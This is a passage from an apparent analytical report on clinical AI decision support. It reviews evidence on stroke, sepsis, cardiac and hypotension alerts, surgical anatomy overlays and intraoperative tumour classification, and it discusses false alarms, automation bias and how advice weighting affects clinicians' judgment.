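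Three recent studies included such transfers. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) covers three years in a Swedish region around Gothenburg. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) covers two Catalan hospitals where a neurologist assesses stroke patients by video. The largest study, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

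| Place | Comparison | Time | Patients' results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gothenburg region | 970 thrombectomy patients, before and after | Scan to puncture fell from 47 to 35 minutes | No significant difference at 24 hours or 90 days |
| Catalonia | 265 transferred patients, before and after | No significant change from arrival to the transfer request; arrival to puncture fell by 31 minutes | No difference at 90 days |
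| England | Patients whose doctors did or did not use the software | 128 minutes in the first hospital with it, 192 without | 47.1% and 45.6% had a good result at discharge; 10.5% died in both groups |

The Catalan result shows how easily an alert can get credit for time saved by other changes. The software estimated the chance of a blocked artery from a plain scan, which was meant to let neurologists transfer patients with a "high probability" result at once, without an angiogram. Instead, the share of patients who had an angiogram at the first hospital rose from 28% to 81%, probably because local radiology departments could now do more of them. As a result, only 42% needed repeat imaging at the large centre, compared with 79% before. Olive-Gadea and colleagues think this explains most of the 31 minutes saved.

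They also suggest that the neurologists preferred to act on findings they could see. A plain-scan result was only "high" or "low", with nothing for them to check, whereas an angiogram alert showed them where to take a second look. Their caution seems justified, since 29% of the patients whom the software rated as low probability went on to have a thrombectomy.

In the Gothenburg region, the time saved came from the smaller hospitals, where the time from scan to puncture fell from 120 to 99 minutes. At the main hospital it was already 36 minutes, and the further fall was not statistically significant. The region did not use the software's messaging functions, but neurologists and thrombectomy specialists could open the scans on their phones wherever the patient was. They could also see automatically generated maps of blood flow, which radiologists previously had to make by hand.

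The maps arrived only about a minute sooner, so most of the time saved came later, during the decision and the journey. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that better access to the images left the specialists less uncertain and reduced the need for phone calls. If so, the software shortened some of the thinking as well as the waiting. Less time thinking doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, 21 British clinicians read stroke scans faster and more accurately with software support. But they read only 20 cases, half of which had a blocked artery, a far higher proportion than in practice.

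### The English evaluation

Nagaratnam and colleagues studied thrombectomy rates among 452,952 patients at 107 hospitals in England's national stroke register. At the 26 hospitals that introduced software from Brainomix, the rate doubled from 2.3% of stroke patients to 4.6%. It also rose at the other 81 hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%. If the rate at the 26 hospitals had grown in the same proportion as elsewhere, it would have reached about 3.7%, or nine fewer thrombectomies for every 1,000 stroke patients than they actually performed.

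This comparison could overstate or understate the software's effect. The health service did not choose the 26 hospitals at random, and installing the software may have led them to improve other parts of their stroke care. But 69% of the comparison hospitals were also using AI software by the end, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

The researchers also compared patients within the 26 hospitals, where doctors used the software for only 54% of patients. Of the patients whose doctors used it, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. Confounding is more serious in this comparison. At some hospitals a doctor may have had to send the scan to the software by hand, and a doctor is more likely to do that after already suspecting a blocked artery. The patients whose doctors used the software also had more severe strokes and had been in better health beforehand,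 both of which make thrombectomy more likely. After adjustment for these differences, their odds of a thrombectomy were 57% higher, or 29% higher with a different method of adjustment. Neither method can adjust for a suspicion that the doctor didn't record.

Four of the paper's authors, including the corresponding author, worked for Brainomix. An NHS award funded the study, and the paper states that people independent of the company carried out the analyses. The company's involvement is a reason to want a randomised trial before accepting the paper's conclusion that hospitals should use such software routinely, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

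### How many alerts are true

Suppose that software has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the patients who have a condition, and 90% specificity, meaning it stays silent for 90% of those who don't. If 2% of patients have the condition, then among 1,000 patients:

| | Alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 patients with the condition | 18 | 2 |
| 980 patients without it | 98 | 882 |

There are 116 alerts, and 18 of them are true, which is 15.5%. This share is called the positive predictive value. With prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity q, it equals

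ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − q))

When a condition is rare, raising sensitivity barely increases the share of alerts that are true. Even if the software caught all 20 patients, 16.9% of its alerts would be true. To make half of the alerts true at the original sensitivity, the developers would have to raise specificity to about 98%.

Using the software on a different group of patients can change the share of alerts that are true more than improving the software would. If 11% of patients had the condition, 53% of the alerts would be true, and if 40% had it, 86% would. The Catalan plain-scan software has a reported sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 87.7%. Olive-Gadea and colleagues cite a prevalence of about 11% for blocked large arteries in low-prevalence settings. At that rate, fewer than half of the Catalan software's alerts would be true, and the researchers conclude that such tools suit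 patients whom a clinician already suspects of having a blockage.

Real figures for sepsis are close to those in the 2% example. In *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, researchers ran a model on past records of 17,441 hospital stays, of which 557 involved sepsis. The model flagged 3,532 stays, about one in five, and 11% of those met the criteria for sepsis.

Even a true alert is useful only if it tells the clinician something new. Suppose doctors have already recognised 14 of the 18 true cases in the table. Then only four of the 116 alerts, or about 3%, identify a case the doctors hadn't recognised. Studies that report only sensitivity and specificity can't show this, because they don't record what the doctor knew when the alert arrived.

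### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when clinicians become less responsive to alerts because many turn out to be false or useless. These alerts are a problem partly because they take time to check. If each check takes two minutes, the 98 false alarms in the table take more than three hours, or nearly 11 minutes for each true case. That leaves clinicians less time for other patients, some of whom may also need urgent care.

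After repeated false alarms, clinicians also come to expect more of them. A clinician who has checked 20 alerts and found three real cases will reasonably pay less attention to the next one, especially when busy. Unlike automation bias, this habit comes from correctly learning that most alerts are false, and it does harm only when an alert is real.

When staff ignore alerts, the software helps fewer patients than its sensitivity suggests. Staff usually respond to 6–45% of alerts, according to researchers cited in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. If they respond to 45% and can't tell which alerts are true, software with 90% sensitivity leads to action for only about 40% of the patients who have the condition.

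Whether a low share of true alerts is acceptable depends on what the clinician must do in response. A quick look or a blood test may be worthwhile for a one-in-six chance of sepsis, but calling in a surgical team usually isn't. Designers can therefore send uncertain alerts to someone who can check the patient quickly, and reserve loud alerts for cases with strong evidence. They can also silence repeated alerts about the same patient.

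Before anyone receives an alert, a hospital can measure the problem by running the software on current patients and hiding its output. Developers call this shadow mode. *Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system* (Rubiera, Bendszus and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test predictions of stroke patients' recovery this way.

### Sepsis

Sepsis is harder to detect than a blocked artery because no single scan or test shows it. The software estimates the probability of sepsis from vital signs, blood results and other data in the patient's electronic record.

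Hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records company. Its first version performed poorly in independent tests. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports one such test, in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports worse results from 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Only 7.6% of alerts were correct when researchers counted sepsis within six hours, and the software caught 14.7% of cases. Without the time limit, 31% of flagged patients had sepsis during their visit. But an alert can speed up treatment only if it comes before doctors act, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a blood culture and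 an antibiotic, so in many cases doctors probably already suspected sepsis when the alert came.

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The new version showed good discrimination, with a C-statistic of 0.82 to 0.92, but its performance varied a lot between institutions and it still produced many false alarms. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

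A team led by Suchi Saria at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. Saria also founded a company, Bayesian Health, to develop the system. Scientific American reports that about 2,000 clinicians at five hospitals used it over two years. According to Freethink, they evaluated almost 90% of its alerts, far above the usual rate. Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower death rate than the others, a difference of 3.3 percentage points.

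This comparison doesn't show what TREWS achieved, because the software had flagged the patients in both groups, and the groups differed in how quickly staff responded. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, rates the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients do better anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit. They may also respond faster to patients who look very ill, which would hide it. The review also describes a study of another sepsis model, whose introduction coincided with a 17% relative fall in deaths. That study compared deaths with a forecast of deaths without the software, which is a better method but not a randomised one.

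Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. Scott and colleagues activated a septic shock alert, based on two machine-learning models, at different sites in random order. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, 39.0% of patients in one group and 38.9% in the other received the early treatment that the alert was meant to encourage. The time to antibiotics didn't change materially either.

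A much larger trial in Saudi Arabia had a better result with a much simpler tool. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues randomised the order in which 45 hospital wards started electronic screening. According to a summary from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the alert used qSOFA, a three-part bedside score, and went to the patient's nurse and doctor when at least two parts were positive. Staff had training in how to respond, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge and document each alert.

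*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports results for 60,055 patients. In the 12 hours after an alert, patients on the screening wards were 30% more likely to have a blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and more than twice as likely to have a doctor order intravenous fluid. Their risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower.

Comparing two different trials can't show that simple scores are better than machine learning. A more likely explanation is that the Saudi alert came with a definite task for a named nurse and doctor, and reached them on general wards, where staff see each patient only now and then and a decline can go unnoticed for hours.

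### Heart attack

In the most urgent kind of heart attack, a clot blocks one of the arteries that supply the heart muscle. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity and can reveal the blockage within minutes. Software that reads the ECG could remove the wait for a qualified doctor to read it, but the patient would still have to wait for the team that opens the artery, as stroke patients do.

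*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a randomised trial of a broader alert, which warned doctors when a patient's ECG suggested a high risk of dying from any cause. Among these high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group. The alert group also received more intensive care, which suggests doctors acted on the warnings.

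A twelvefold difference in cardiac deaths is too large to accept uncritically. It was a secondary result in a subgroup, and the confidence interval for the reduction in risk ran from 44% to 99%. The researchers say they don't yet know exactly how the alert reduced deaths. It may have drawn attention to patients nobody was worried about, which would be a different benefit from treating a recognised heart attack sooner. A trial of whether the alert speeds up treatment would have to measure the time from the ECG to the opening of the artery.

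### Cardiac arrest

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description and then coach the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed such calls in Copenhagen. When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, it showed the dispatcher an on-screen alert in only a randomly selected half of the calls.

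The software flagged 5,242 calls, of which 654, or about one in eight, were cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet across all calls the software detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working alone.

Part of the explanation is that dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests that the software flagged. Without the alert they missed fewer than 10% of them, so even if they had obeyed every alert, recognition could have risen by less than 10 percentage points. About seven in eight alerts were false, so dispatchers also had little reason to trust one that contradicted their own impression. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, and the benefit might be larger at a call centre where dispatchers miss more arrests.

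Inside hospitals, alerts are meant to catch a patient's decline before the heart stops. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes 11 American hospitals that sent Epic's deterioration alerts to rapid response teams, groups of clinicians who go to patients in trouble. Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk, so differences between the patients accounted for part of the fall.

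The 2026 review that describes the trial by Scott and colleagues also covers a study of the same Epic score by Gallo and colleagues. When the score crossed a threshold, a nurse and a doctor met to discuss the patient. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should have been about equally ill. The meeting was associated with a 10.4 percentage point drop in how often patients needed an escalation of care. The alert added deliberation because it made two clinicians discuss a patient they might otherwise have left until the next round.

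### From minutes saved to better outcomes

Of the stroke studies with a 90-day follow-up, only the pooled analysis by Dantas and colleagues found a significant improvement in recovery. The simplest reason the others did not is that the time saved was small compared with everything else that affects recovery. If saving 11 minutes makes at most 1.7 more patients in every hundred independent, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 12,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the true gain is one in a hundred, it would need about 36,000 in each group. The Houston trial had 243 patients in all, so its finding of no significant difference was to be expected whether or not the software helped.

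A similar problem affects a trial of software that reviews sepsis care. Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, randomised doctors to receive rapid feedback from a language model on whether they had followed the national standard for treating sepsis. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but that deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. With 301 patients, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on deaths. Some parts of the standard may also do little for patients, in which case better compliance would not save lives even in a larger trial.

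Delays later in treatment can cancel out the time an alert saves. If the thrombectomy team is at home and nobody calls it until a specialist has examined the scan, alerting the specialist ten minutes sooner can get the woman with the stroke treated ten minutes sooner. But the earlier alert won't speed up her treatment if the treatment room is occupied for the next hour. In Houston, the saving was 14.3 minutes for patients who did not receive the clot-dissolving drug and 6.6 minutes, which was not statistically significant, for those who did. Giving the drug may have occupied staff who would otherwise have been preparing for the procedure, though the difference could also be chance.

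For the same reason, one hospital's results don't carry over to another. Karlsson and colleagues cite an American centre that cut its door-to-groin time by 86 minutes, from 207 minutes. A hospital that already takes 36 minutes from scan to puncture can't save nearly as much.

Some patients have little to gain from faster treatment. In the Gothenburg region, doctors chose patients for thrombectomy partly by their blood-flow maps. Karlsson and colleagues point out that patients who still qualify after a long transfer may have slow-growing strokes, so a few minutes matter less to them. Other patients have already lost most of the tissue that treatment could save. Patients between these two groups gain the most, but an average over all patients understates their benefit.

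Door-to-groin time also excludes patients who never have the puncture. It therefore omits false alarms that bring a team in at night and patients whom the software missed and nobody treated. A hospital could report faster treatment while missing as many patients as before and waking its staff for more false alarms.

Finding patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed may do more good than treating the others faster. Suppose a thrombectomy raises a patient's chance of independence by 20 percentage points. If software caused the nine extra thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients that the English figures suggest, about 1.8 more people would be independent. At the English rate, 46 of the 1,000 would have a thrombectomy, and treating all of them 11 minutes sooner would make between 0.4 and 0.8 more people independent.

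## Advice given during an operation

During a gallbladder operation, the surgeon is already studying the anatomy and may be about to cut, so any advice has to arrive between movements. A stroke alert, by contrast, reaches a specialist who has not yet started on the case.

Some software gives the surgeon new evidence. For example, it can identify the type of a brain tumour from a sample just removed, which the surgeon could not do by eye. Other software directs attention by colouring a structure already in view. Software can also recommend the next step, for instance by marking in green the tissue that is safe to cut. A surgeon who learns the type of tumour still has to decide how much of it to remove, but a surgeon who simply follows the green marking lets the software decide where to cut.

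### How an overlay labels anatomy

In keyhole surgery the surgeon works from a live video, and software can analyse the same video one frame at a time. A neural network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to each structure on a fixed list, which may include the gallbladder and the cystic duct. The software then colours each pixel according to its most probable structure and overlays the colours on the video. Engineers call this semantic segmentation. The network learns from frames in which people have traced the structures by hand.

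In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022) describe two programs that can give different kinds of advice from the same video of gallbladder surgery. DeepCVS, which their own group developed, labels the anatomy and then assesses whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety. GoNoGoNet, from another group, marks areas as safe or unsafe to dissect, which is much closer to telling the surgeon what to do next.

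Developers usually score an overlay by how well the coloured area overlaps the area an expert traced. If the cystic duct covers 1,000 pixels and the software colours 900 of them, the score is the same whether the missing 100 form a thin strip along the edge or the whole segment where the duct joins the common bile duct, but missing that segment is far more dangerous. *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?*, a study of robotic surgery on the oesophagus, notes that the clinical relevance of the usual scores remains unclear. *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (2026), a review of such systems in general surgery, found that researchers evaluate them inconsistently.

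### Delay, movement and unusual anatomy

An overlay always shows where a structure was a moment ago. In *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, a study of stomach operations, the software took an average of 31.8 milliseconds to process a frame. If the camera moves so that tissue crosses the view at 30 millimetres a second, the colours trail the tissue by about a millimetre, plus any lag from the camera and screen. Surgeons can usually hold the camera still before they cut, which lets the overlay catch up.

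Movement causes other problems that a faster processor can't solve. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, points out that pulling on tissue shifts structures relative to each other, and that blood, smoke, fat and instruments repeatedly hide them. A network that treats each frame separately may label the same tissue differently from frame to frame. Developers can steady the overlay's colours by averaging over several frames, but the overlay then responds more slowly when the view changes. At 30 frames a second, averaging over ten frames uses information up to a third of a second old.

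Unusual anatomy is more dangerous because the error can persist. Suppose inflammation has pulled a patient's common bile duct up to where the cystic duct normally lies. A network trained mostly on ordinary anatomy may mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct, the same mistake the surgeon is likely to make. The overlay would then seem to confirm the surgeon's error in the kind of case where a second opinion matters most.

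The surgeon also has information that the software lacks. According to the review of gallbladder systems, surgeons combine the picture with touch, earlier scans and their knowledge of anatomical variants, while most of the software has only the two-dimensional video. The software cannot rule out a duct that nobody has yet exposed, so there may still be one behind a patch of fat that it leaves uncoloured.

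A wrong label can cause a permanent injury if it is on the screen when the surgeon cuts, but it does little harm while the surgeon is exploring, because the next view may correct it. Average accuracy over a whole operation is therefore a poor measure of safety, since it gives an hour of harmless frames far more weight than the few seconds before the cut.

### Whether overlays help surgeons see

The case for overlays is strongest for less experienced surgeons. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study of gallbladder surgery, tested trainees with five or six years of postgraduate experience. Those without the software identified the surface of the gallbladder with only 62% accuracy. Those with it identified the surface more precisely and chose safer places to start dissecting. The researchers note that less experienced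 surgeons often do these operations as emergencies, when inflammation makes the anatomy harder to identify.

*Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) reports that seeing the software's output led surgeons to change their markings in 27% of cases, and that 70% of those changes were judged safer. Changes judged safer therefore occurred in about 19% of all cases, and other changes in about 8%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the changes in that 8% were harmful.

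For experts the benefit is less clear. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomised surgeons to watch videos of real injuries during bowel operations, with or without an overlay. Recognition of one of the injuries was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay (confidence interval −7.4 to 20.8). Among surgeons with a specialist certificate in keyhole surgery, 70.4% recognised it with the overlay and 84.6% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers speculate that the overlay's colours may distract experts or disrupt the way they normally search a picture.

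### When the overlay is wrong

In *The surgeon in the loop*, Morais, Filicori and colleagues (2026) showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations with mock overlays, some correct and some wrong. The surgeons accepted the correct overlays 76.9% of the time and the wrong ones 60.6% of the time (43 of 71 cases).

A surgeon's approval was therefore weak evidence that an overlay was right. If 90% of overlays were correct and surgeons responded to them at these rates, about 8% of the overlays they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10% of all overlays.

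In the checking formula from earlier in the report, d is 39%, the share of errors the surgeons caught, and f is 23%, the share of correct overlays they rejected. If every mistake counted equally, and rejecting a wrong overlay always led to the right answer, checking would improve accuracy only for software that was right less than about 63% of the time.

But a surgeon who accepts a wrong overlay may cut the common bile duct, whereas one who rejects a correct overlay usually just spends longer looking. If wrongly accepting an overlay did 100 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, even this unreliable checking would be worthwhile unless the software was right more than 99% of the time.

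The 60.6% is a rough estimate. Treating the 71 judgments as independent gives a confidence interval from about 49% to 71%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the same surgeons made several judgments each.

The acceptance rate also does not measure how often overlays mislead surgeons. That would require a control condition in which surgeons identified the anatomy in the same frames without an overlay. Some of those who accepted a wrong label might have made the same mistake unaided, as the trainees in the pilot study often did. The overlay may have caused nearly all of the errors, or only about half if half of these surgeons would have made them anyway. The concern about automation bias in surgery, which *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* also raises, depends on this missing comparison.

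In a real operation, unlike in a study using still frames, a surgeon who is unsure could move the camera, lift the gallbladder or clear more tissue, and might then notice that the label was wrong. But a surgeon who is also controlling instruments and watching for bleeding may give the overlay less scrutiny than someone studying a picture. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, another study based on a still image, lists changing viewpoints, anatomical variation and mental workload as factors that could alter its results. The acceptance rate in live surgery could therefore be higher or lower than 60.6%.

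The effect of time pressure needs a separate test. Researchers could randomise surgeons to judge the same overlays with or without a deadline, and count how many incorrect overlays each group accepted. Recording how often surgeons asked for another view would also be useful, because in the operating room that is usually better than accepting or rejecting an overlay at once.

### First uses in live operations

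Mascagni and colleagues ran their software during three gallbladder operations in Strasbourg in November 2021. It analysed about 60 frames a second without malfunctioning, and all three patients went home the same day. However, the researchers hid the output from the surgeons so that an error could not affect the operation. The study showed that the software could keep up with live surgery, but the "assistance" in the paper's title refers to what the system might do later.

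In the study of stomach operations, surgeons did have the overlay while they operated on 15 consecutive patients. No surgeon reported a noticeable delay or found the colours distracting. The researchers state that occasional wrong labels did not harm decisions, because the surgeons kept assessing the anatomy themselves. This is possible, but the surgeons in the experiment by Morais and colleagues could do the same, and they accepted most of the wrong labels. With 15 operations and no comparison group, the study can't show whether wrong labels harmed decisions.

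The best-known case is an operation in May 2026 at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery, part of University College London Hospitals. TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) reports that the patient, 48-year-old Rhys Hibbert, had an 11-millimetre tumour on his pituitary gland, which lies at the base of the brain near the optic nerves and major arteries. Health officials said that an error of even a millimetre there can cause blindness, a stroke or death, so the millimetre of lag in the earlier example would matter.

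ETV Bharat's *AI Has Entered The Operating Room* (2026) reports that researchers at University College London (UCL) had trained the system on recorded and annotated operations, and that surgeons had already trained with it. During the operation, it coloured structures that the team needed to protect. The brain tumour charity brainstrust stresses that the AI did not perform the operation. Hibbert's vision improved, and he has returned to work.

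The National's *UCL surgeons pioneer AI aided brain tumour operation* (2026) reports UCL's view that the system allowed more precise decisions. One successful operation can't establish this, because experienced pituitary surgeons also protect their patients' sight without such software, and nobody can know how this patient would have fared with the screen off. In its announcement, quoted in Paone's *UK hospital touts ‘first use’ of AI to support neurosurgeon* (2026), the hospital claimed a first for neurosurgery. About a week into the month after Hibbert's operation, surgeons at St Mark's, a London bowel hospital, used another live colour-coding tool, which Hello Rayo's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* (2026) called a first for the UK.

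A trial of live AI analysis in pituitary surgery at the same London hospital shows the overlay on tablets to the trainee surgeons and nurses, not to the lead surgeon, according to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations. The team can then follow the anatomy and anticipate the next step without the surgeon stopping to explain, and a wrong label is less likely to guide the surgeon's hand directly. The registration gives June 2026 as the expected start, so the arrangement in Hibbert's operation may have been different.

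*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* describes a system that worked in six of the eight pituitary operations where researchers planned to use it, and did not measurably distract the main surgeon. Staff found it fairly easy to use but rated their trust in it at only 4.3 out of 7. They criticised the way instruments distorted the overlay and the system's accuracy at the carotid arteries, the major vessels on either side of the gland. Surgeons most need accurate labels at those arteries and when an instrument is in view.

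The review of gallbladder systems found no controlled evidence that overlays reduce bile duct injuries, so larger studies will have to test whether they do. One registered trial, also listed on Syfrah, has a control group and tests GoNoGoNet and DeepCVS on a separate monitor, which surgeons can ask to have turned off at any time. But bile duct injuries are rare. If they happen in 3 of every 1,000 operations and an overlay prevents half of them, a trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Smaller trials can measure whether surgeons achieve the critical view more often, which is useful as long as the trials don't rely on the software alone to assess the view.

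### Identifying a tumour during surgery

A neurosurgeon removing a brain tumour has to decide how much to take. Leaving tumour behind can let it regrow, while removing too much can damage speech or movement. The best balance depends partly on the type of tumour, which the surgeon often doesn't know for certain. A pathologist can examine a frozen slice during the operation, but some types look alike under a microscope.

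*Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery* (Vermeulen, Pagès-Gallego and colleagues, 2023) introduced Sturgeon, a program that identifies a tumour's type from its DNA. A portable sequencer reads DNA from a sample and detects chemical marks called methylation, which form different patterns in different tumours. In the time available, the sequencer reads only a small, random part of the pattern, so the developers trained a neural network to recognise tumours from such fragments. If the network's confidence is too low, it gives no diagnosis.

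In tests on 50 stored samples, Sturgeon correctly diagnosed 45 within 40 minutes of the start of sequencing and gave no diagnosis for the other five. The researchers then used it during 25 operations, with a total turnaround of less than 90 minutes. It was correct in 18 of them (72%) and did not reach the confidence threshold in the other seven. It was never wrong in the 18 operations where it gave a diagnosis, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true error rate as high as 15%.

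A test that takes ninety minutes is too slow for a surgeon about to clip a duct. It can be fast enough in a brain operation if the surgeon takes the sample early and has other work to do before deciding how much tissue to remove, because waiting for the result then adds little or no time. If a confident diagnosis would change the plan for one patient in five, and the test has a 72% chance of giving one, it would change about 14% of operations.

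*Foundation models for fast, label-free detection of glioma infiltration* (Kondepudi, Pekmezci and colleagues, 2024) describes FastGlioma, a system for checking whether tumour remains at the edge of the surgical cavity. The surgeon removes a small piece of tissue, a laser microscope images it without the usual staining, and the software scores how much tumour has spread into it. A low-resolution scan takes about ten seconds.

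The software had a C-statistic of 0.92 among 220 patients with diffuse gliomas, which are tumours that grow into the surrounding brain. The University of Michigan, which led the work, reported that the software missed high-risk remaining tumour 3.8% of the time, compared with nearly 25% for the usual surgical guidance from scans or fluorescent dye.

A high FastGlioma score means that tumour is probably present at that spot, but it doesn't show whether the surgeon should remove it, because the same spot may control the patient's speech. The score also doesn't cover tissue that the surgeon didn't sample. Both papers measured how well the software identified tumours, not whether patients lived longer or kept more of their abilities. Better evidence should help on average, but it could lead some surgeons to remove tissue they should have left.

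### Predicting low blood pressure

The anaesthetist also receives advice during an operation. Low blood pressure is common under anaesthesia and is associated with damage to the kidneys and heart. The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by the medical device company Edwards Lifesciences, uses the shape of the pressure wave in an artery to estimate whether the patient's mean pressure will soon fall below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). An alarm sounds when the index passes a threshold, usually 85 out of 100.

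The alarm warns of a problem that hasn't happened yet. In the trials, it came with instructions suggesting whether to give fluid, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, or one that strengthens the heartbeat. With those instructions, the system comes close to specifying the next step. But a small dose of such a drug wears off within minutes, so the anaesthetist can act on weaker evidence than a surgeon needs to make a cut.

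Two randomised trials in 2020 reached opposite results. Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues ran one in Amsterdam (*Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*), and Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues ran the other in the United States (*Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery*). Both measured how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg, averaged over the operation. A patient who spent 10 minutes of a 200-minute operation at 55 mmHg would score 0.5 mmHg. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues later tested for kidney injury at 28 Spanish hospitals (*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, 2025).

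| Trial | Patients | Measure | With the index | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wijnberge and colleagues | 60 | Median depth of low pressure over time | 0.10 mmHg | 0.44 mmHg |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 214 | Median depth of low pressure over time | 0.14 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |
| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues | 917 | Moderate or severe kidney injury | 6.1% | 7.0% |

In Amsterdam, the median time each patient spent with low blood pressure was about 33 minutes without the index and 8 with it. The American trial may have found no such effect partly because its patients had little low blood pressure to prevent. Even without the index, their median was close to the Amsterdam median with it. The American anaesthetists also gave no treatment after about half of the alarms. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have come too late, that the instructions were complicated,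 or that staff ignored the warnings.

The index may also be less informative than its accuracy in early tests suggested. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) examined how the developers chose their data. The examples of stable patients included only periods when the pressure was above 75 mmHg. A reading of 70 could therefore appear in the data only when low pressure followed, which made low pressure look much easier to predict than it is. In practice, many patients stay at 70 without getting worse. If the index mostly reflects the current pressure, an anaesthetist could get a similar warning by setting the ordinary pressure alarm higher.

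The Spanish trial tested kidney injury, an outcome that matters more to patients, but the difference it found could easily be due to chance. With only about 60 cases across both groups, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Brief low blood pressure may also often be a sign of a frail patient or a difficult operation, in which case correcting it would do little to protect the kidneys.

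## How AI advice and time pressure change clinicians' own judgment

The anaesthetists in the American trial gave no treatment after about half of the alarms, while the surgeons who saw wrong overlays accepted most of them. Researchers need to compare what clinicians thought before the advice arrived with what they decided afterwards to find out whether time pressure makes clinicians rely on software more, and whether that helps or harms patients.

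### Weight of advice

When a judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a surgeon estimates the frail man's risk of dying after surgery at 20%, sees POTTER's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The surgeon has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the surgeon ignored POTTER, 1 if the surgeon adopted its estimate, and −0.25 if the surgeon reacted against the advice and went down to 15%.

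A high weight on advice helps only if the advice is more accurate than the first estimate. If the man's true risk is 40%, the surgeon who moved to 30% halved the error and should have moved further. If the true risk is 20%, the surgeon's first estimate was correct and the move introduced a 10-point error.

Nobody knows the true risk at the time, but there is a weight that works best on average. If the errors of the surgeon and the software are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, it is

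s² / (s² + m²)

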